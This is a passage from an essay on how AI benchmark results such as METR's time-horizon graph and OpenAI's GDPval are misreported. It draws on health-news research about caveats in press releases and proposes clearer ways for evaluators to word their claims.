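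METR has tried to correct these misreadings. The paper's title had become *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by the time it appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In January 2026, METR published a note by Kwa on the graph's limits (METR, 2026), and in February it opened a results page with answers to common misunderstandings. The page came nearly a year after the graph began to circulate, and people who had seen only a screenshot had no reason to look for the page.

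People who reuse a result may be more likely to repeat a warning if it appears on the chart itself. In May, METR added a notice to the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, followed the notice and left out models measured above 16 hours when it extended the trend. It also stated that a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended, and called its dates "an extrapolation if the fitted trend continues". One careful research paper is weak evidence of how journalists or investors would respond to such a notice.

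When METR released its updated results in November, it used the title to limit them to capabilities relevant to AI research and to warn that these were getting harder to measure. MIT Technology Review published a second article, which Newsroom America summarized under a headline that contrasted gains on "verifiable tasks" with weaker judgment. This time an important qualification reached the headline, probably because METR had made the weaker results part of its main finding. But the summary introduced a new error by giving the doubling time in the original graph as four months instead of seven.

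### What happens to caveats in health news

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. About a third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a release did this, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. For claims that applied animal research to people, the figures were 86% and 10%.

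Sumner and colleagues found that much of the exaggeration people blame on journalists was already in university press releases. The study was observational, so part of the link between exaggeration in releases and in news could come from findings that press officers and journalists are both inclined to exaggerate. The study found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

In 2016 the same group added press releases from scientific journals to its sample, bringing the total to 996 releases. Releases with caveats got no less coverage than those without, and the odds that a news story contained a caveat were more than nine times as high when the release had one.

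Adams and colleagues (2019) then ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with nine press offices and 312 releases. Some releases had their headlines and main claims rewritten to fit the evidence, some gained a caveat stating whether the study could show causation, and some had both changes. The results for caveats were inconclusive, partly because press officers had begun to write more cautiously in every group. Caveats appeared in 15% of news stories in the groups assigned them and 10% in the others.

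When the researchers compared releases by what they actually contained, caveats appeared in 20% of stories if the release had one and in almost none if it did not. This comparison is no longer randomized, so more cautious press officers may differ in other ways. Neither comparison gave clear evidence that caveats reduced a release's coverage.

Even on the favourable figure, four out of five stories left out the caveat. Main claims did better, fitting the evidence in 67% of stories when the release's own claim did and in 39% when it did not. This gives evaluators a reason to put the most important limit in the claim itself, where a journalist would have to rewrite the sentence to remove it.

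The results may not fully apply to AI. A health study typically reaches reporters through a press office, while an AI result may reach more people through a developer's launch post or an investor's screenshot. Health reporters have also had decades to learn that correlation is weak evidence of causation, but few reporters understand pass rates or human baselines as well.

### What to put in the claim

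Evaluators should name the kind of task in the first sentence. METR's new title adds only the word "software," but a paralegal can tell from it that the result isn't directly about her work. Phrases like "office documents" or "freelance design projects" would make the scope of other benchmarks just as clear and prevent people from treating a score on one kind of work as a score on all of it.

Evaluators need to state what a percentage is a percentage of. OpenAI listed 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, and readers could not tell that this included partial credit. "Fully completed 34% of projects" is harder to misunderstand, even if somebody copies only that phrase. In comparisons with professionals, evaluators can report wins, ties and losses separately so that nobody mistakes a tie for a win.

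A single number also doesn't show how performance changes with difficulty. METR's launch post described the models of early 2025 better than any of the headlines did. The models almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about 4 hours. Together with the 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, these figures give readers a fair picture without requiring any knowledge of statistics, and make it clear that the models could not reliably do an hour's work.

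Uncertainty intervals keep readers from taking small differences seriously. Kwa wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. An announcement could give the range first, then the central estimate rounded to the nearest hour. Published intervals may be too narrow because they leave out some sources of error. ErnestScribbler found that METR's intervals widened by 14% after accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans.

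Readers also need to know which people the evaluators compared the model with. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes. Evaluators can write "eight hours for a skilled person new to the project" so that a manager doesn't read the result as a full day of an experienced employee's work.

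Results on messier work should appear beside the main result, not in an appendix. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both. Readers who see only the first finding may decide that progress is confined to tidy tasks, and those who see neither will probably expect the model to do as well in an office as on the test.

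Evaluators should include the date, the model's name and the version of the test with each claim. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached fourth place on a prominent index of AI ability. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the model lost that position about a week later, when the index changed. The description "fourth on version 4 of the index in October 2026" remains true after such an update, unlike "the world's fourth-best model". Dates matter just as much when reporting failures, as in the headline that agents fail three out of four job tasks.

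Evaluators can also list the wrong conclusions they expect people to draw. METR does this well on its results page. For example, it asks in ordinary words whether an eight-hour horizon means that AI can automate all jobs, then answers no and explains why. Such a list is most useful next to the chart on the day of the announcement.

If readers are likely to apply a result to jobs, the evaluator can state what evidence is missing. For a legal benchmark, the announcement might include: "We tested research and drafting. We did not measure how much time law firms would save after checking the work, or whether they would employ fewer paralegals." Answering those questions would take trials in law firms and, later, employment data.

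### What existing guidance covers

Guidance for evaluators covers many of these points, although mostly for technical readers. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which gives voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST encourages evaluators to estimate statistical uncertainty, share details of how they ran the test, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports.

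STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in 2025, covers the reports that developers publish about new models. Its first version applies to tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers should report how they built and scored the test, how hard they tried to get good performance from the model, how people did on the same questions, and which results would have changed their conclusion. The last requirement would be valuable for office-work benchmarks too. If a company says a score of 85% means its model is ready for professional work, readers could ask what score would have meant it wasn't ready.

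Bean and colleagues' checklist for construct validity is most useful before evaluators run a test. In October 2026, Fithian proposed that evaluators publish one measure, the time horizon, with diagnostic plots that let readers see whether the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI across the whole range of task lengths. These plots will become more necessary as evaluators add longer tasks and apply the method to new kinds of work. They would help specialists reject bad estimates, but few newspaper readers would know how to use them.

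An evaluator could follow all of this guidance in a technical report and still announce the result as "AI abilities are doubling every seven months". Extending the rules to abstracts, launch posts and chart captions would take little work, since the evaluator already has the information.

### Three claims rewritten

The first column of the table has three published claims, and the second has versions of them that a journalist could print without explaining the method.

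| Published claim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| "Large language models' abilities are doubling every seven months" (Semafor, July 2025) | The length of software task that the best AI models complete about half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, according to METR, which measures length by how long a skilled person takes. |
| "Claude is about as good as a human for government work" (Transformer, 2025) | In an OpenAI test in September 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as an experienced professional's in 48% of comparisons on 220 office assignments. |
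| "AI can already do the work of 12% of America's workforce" (CBS News, November 2025) | Existing AI tools could technically perform skills that account for about 12% of US wages, researchers estimate, but they did not test how well the tools do the work or predict job losses. |

The second rewrite drops government work because the public part of the test had only 25 government assignments. It also accounts for ties with the phrase "at least as good as". An evaluator could add that the assignments came with full instructions, which matters to a manager considering using the model.

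The accurate versions are two to four times as long as the originals, which is a problem for headlines. But a short version can still name the right quantity. "AI tools overlap with skills worth 12% of US wages" is ten words, one fewer than the CBS headline. It is less alarming because it describes a share of wages rather than a share of the workforce.

None of the rewrites supports a claim about how many people will lose their jobs. For the first, a reporter would need to ask how often models succeed at a particular occupation's tasks and how much time they save once checking their work is counted. The second already concerns professional assignments, so the next step is a trial in real offices. For the third, someone would first have to test whether the tools can do the work at all.

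### The cost of caveats

Too many qualifications can cause readers to miss a true warning. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network had important limits, including a lack of security staff and a setup error that helped the model. A summary that began with those limits might lead a small company to ignore a large advance in hacking ability. It would be better to begin with the finding that the model broke into a well-protected network in every run without human help, and then explain the limits.

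A wide interval may also lead people to think that evaluators know nothing. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of between 5.3 and 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is about six times the 50 minutes METR had measured for one of the best models a year earlier. "At least five hours, and possibly much longer" conveys both the uncertainty and the progress. In the Sky News report, METR's Joel Becker similarly admitted that METR was increasingly nervous about its measurements while insisting that the situation was serious.

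Critics can turn a list of limitations into a reason to dismiss the whole result. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI researcher Nathan Witkin credited METR with being open about its unrealistic tasks, but elsewhere called the evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". That is too strong, since the growth rate has held up in reanalyses even though individual models' horizons are uncertain. Kwa's January note guards against this reading by following the limitations with the conclusions Kwa still stands by.

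Developers and evaluators mostly have an incentive to report the simple number. The New York Times described AI companies as fighting to outdo one another's time horizons, and a developer that announces only outright wins will look worse than a rival that includes ties. Evaluators benefit from attention too. METR's launch post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs there, and a chart that investors and journalists discuss for a year presumably helps an evaluator recruit staff and raise funds.

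A single company has little reason to change how it reports results, but leaderboards and conferences could require the same format from everyone. Epoch AI already shows GDPval win rates without ties by default, which removes the advantage of counting ties as wins. The health studies suggest that evaluators may overestimate how much attention they would lose by reporting results carefully.

### What researchers have tested on readers

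Some of this advice rests on experiments with readers, though in other fields. In experiments published in 2017, Adams and colleagues found that people read "makes" as a stronger causal claim than "can make", and "can make" as stronger than "might cause", but did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked to". Readers may therefore take a headline that AI "might replace" accountants as a weaker claim than one that AI "can replace" them, but swapping one cautious phrase for another may not change how they read it.

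Bott and colleagues (2019) found that caveats in science news made readers more cautious about the findings without making the stories less interesting. In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range reduced trust in a figure only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. This supports printing "between 5 and 66 hours" rather than "there is some uncertainty about this estimate".

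The other practices rest mainly on judgment. They include naming the task population, separating ties from wins, describing the human baseline, showing several success rates and listing wrong conclusions readers might draw. These practices respond to mistakes people have made, but a fix that seems obvious to an evaluator may not help a reader. For example, someone who learns that a model succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks may still picture it doing half of each day's work.

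Evaluators could test a revised announcement by showing it to half of a group, showing the other half the usual version, and asking everyone whether the model could do a paralegal's work for a day. If 60% of people drew the wrong conclusion from the usual version and 45% from the revised one, a test with about 350 readers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes each, this would take about 29 hours of readers' time, compared with the 2,529 hours of human attempts at tasks that METR used for its original time-horizon paper.
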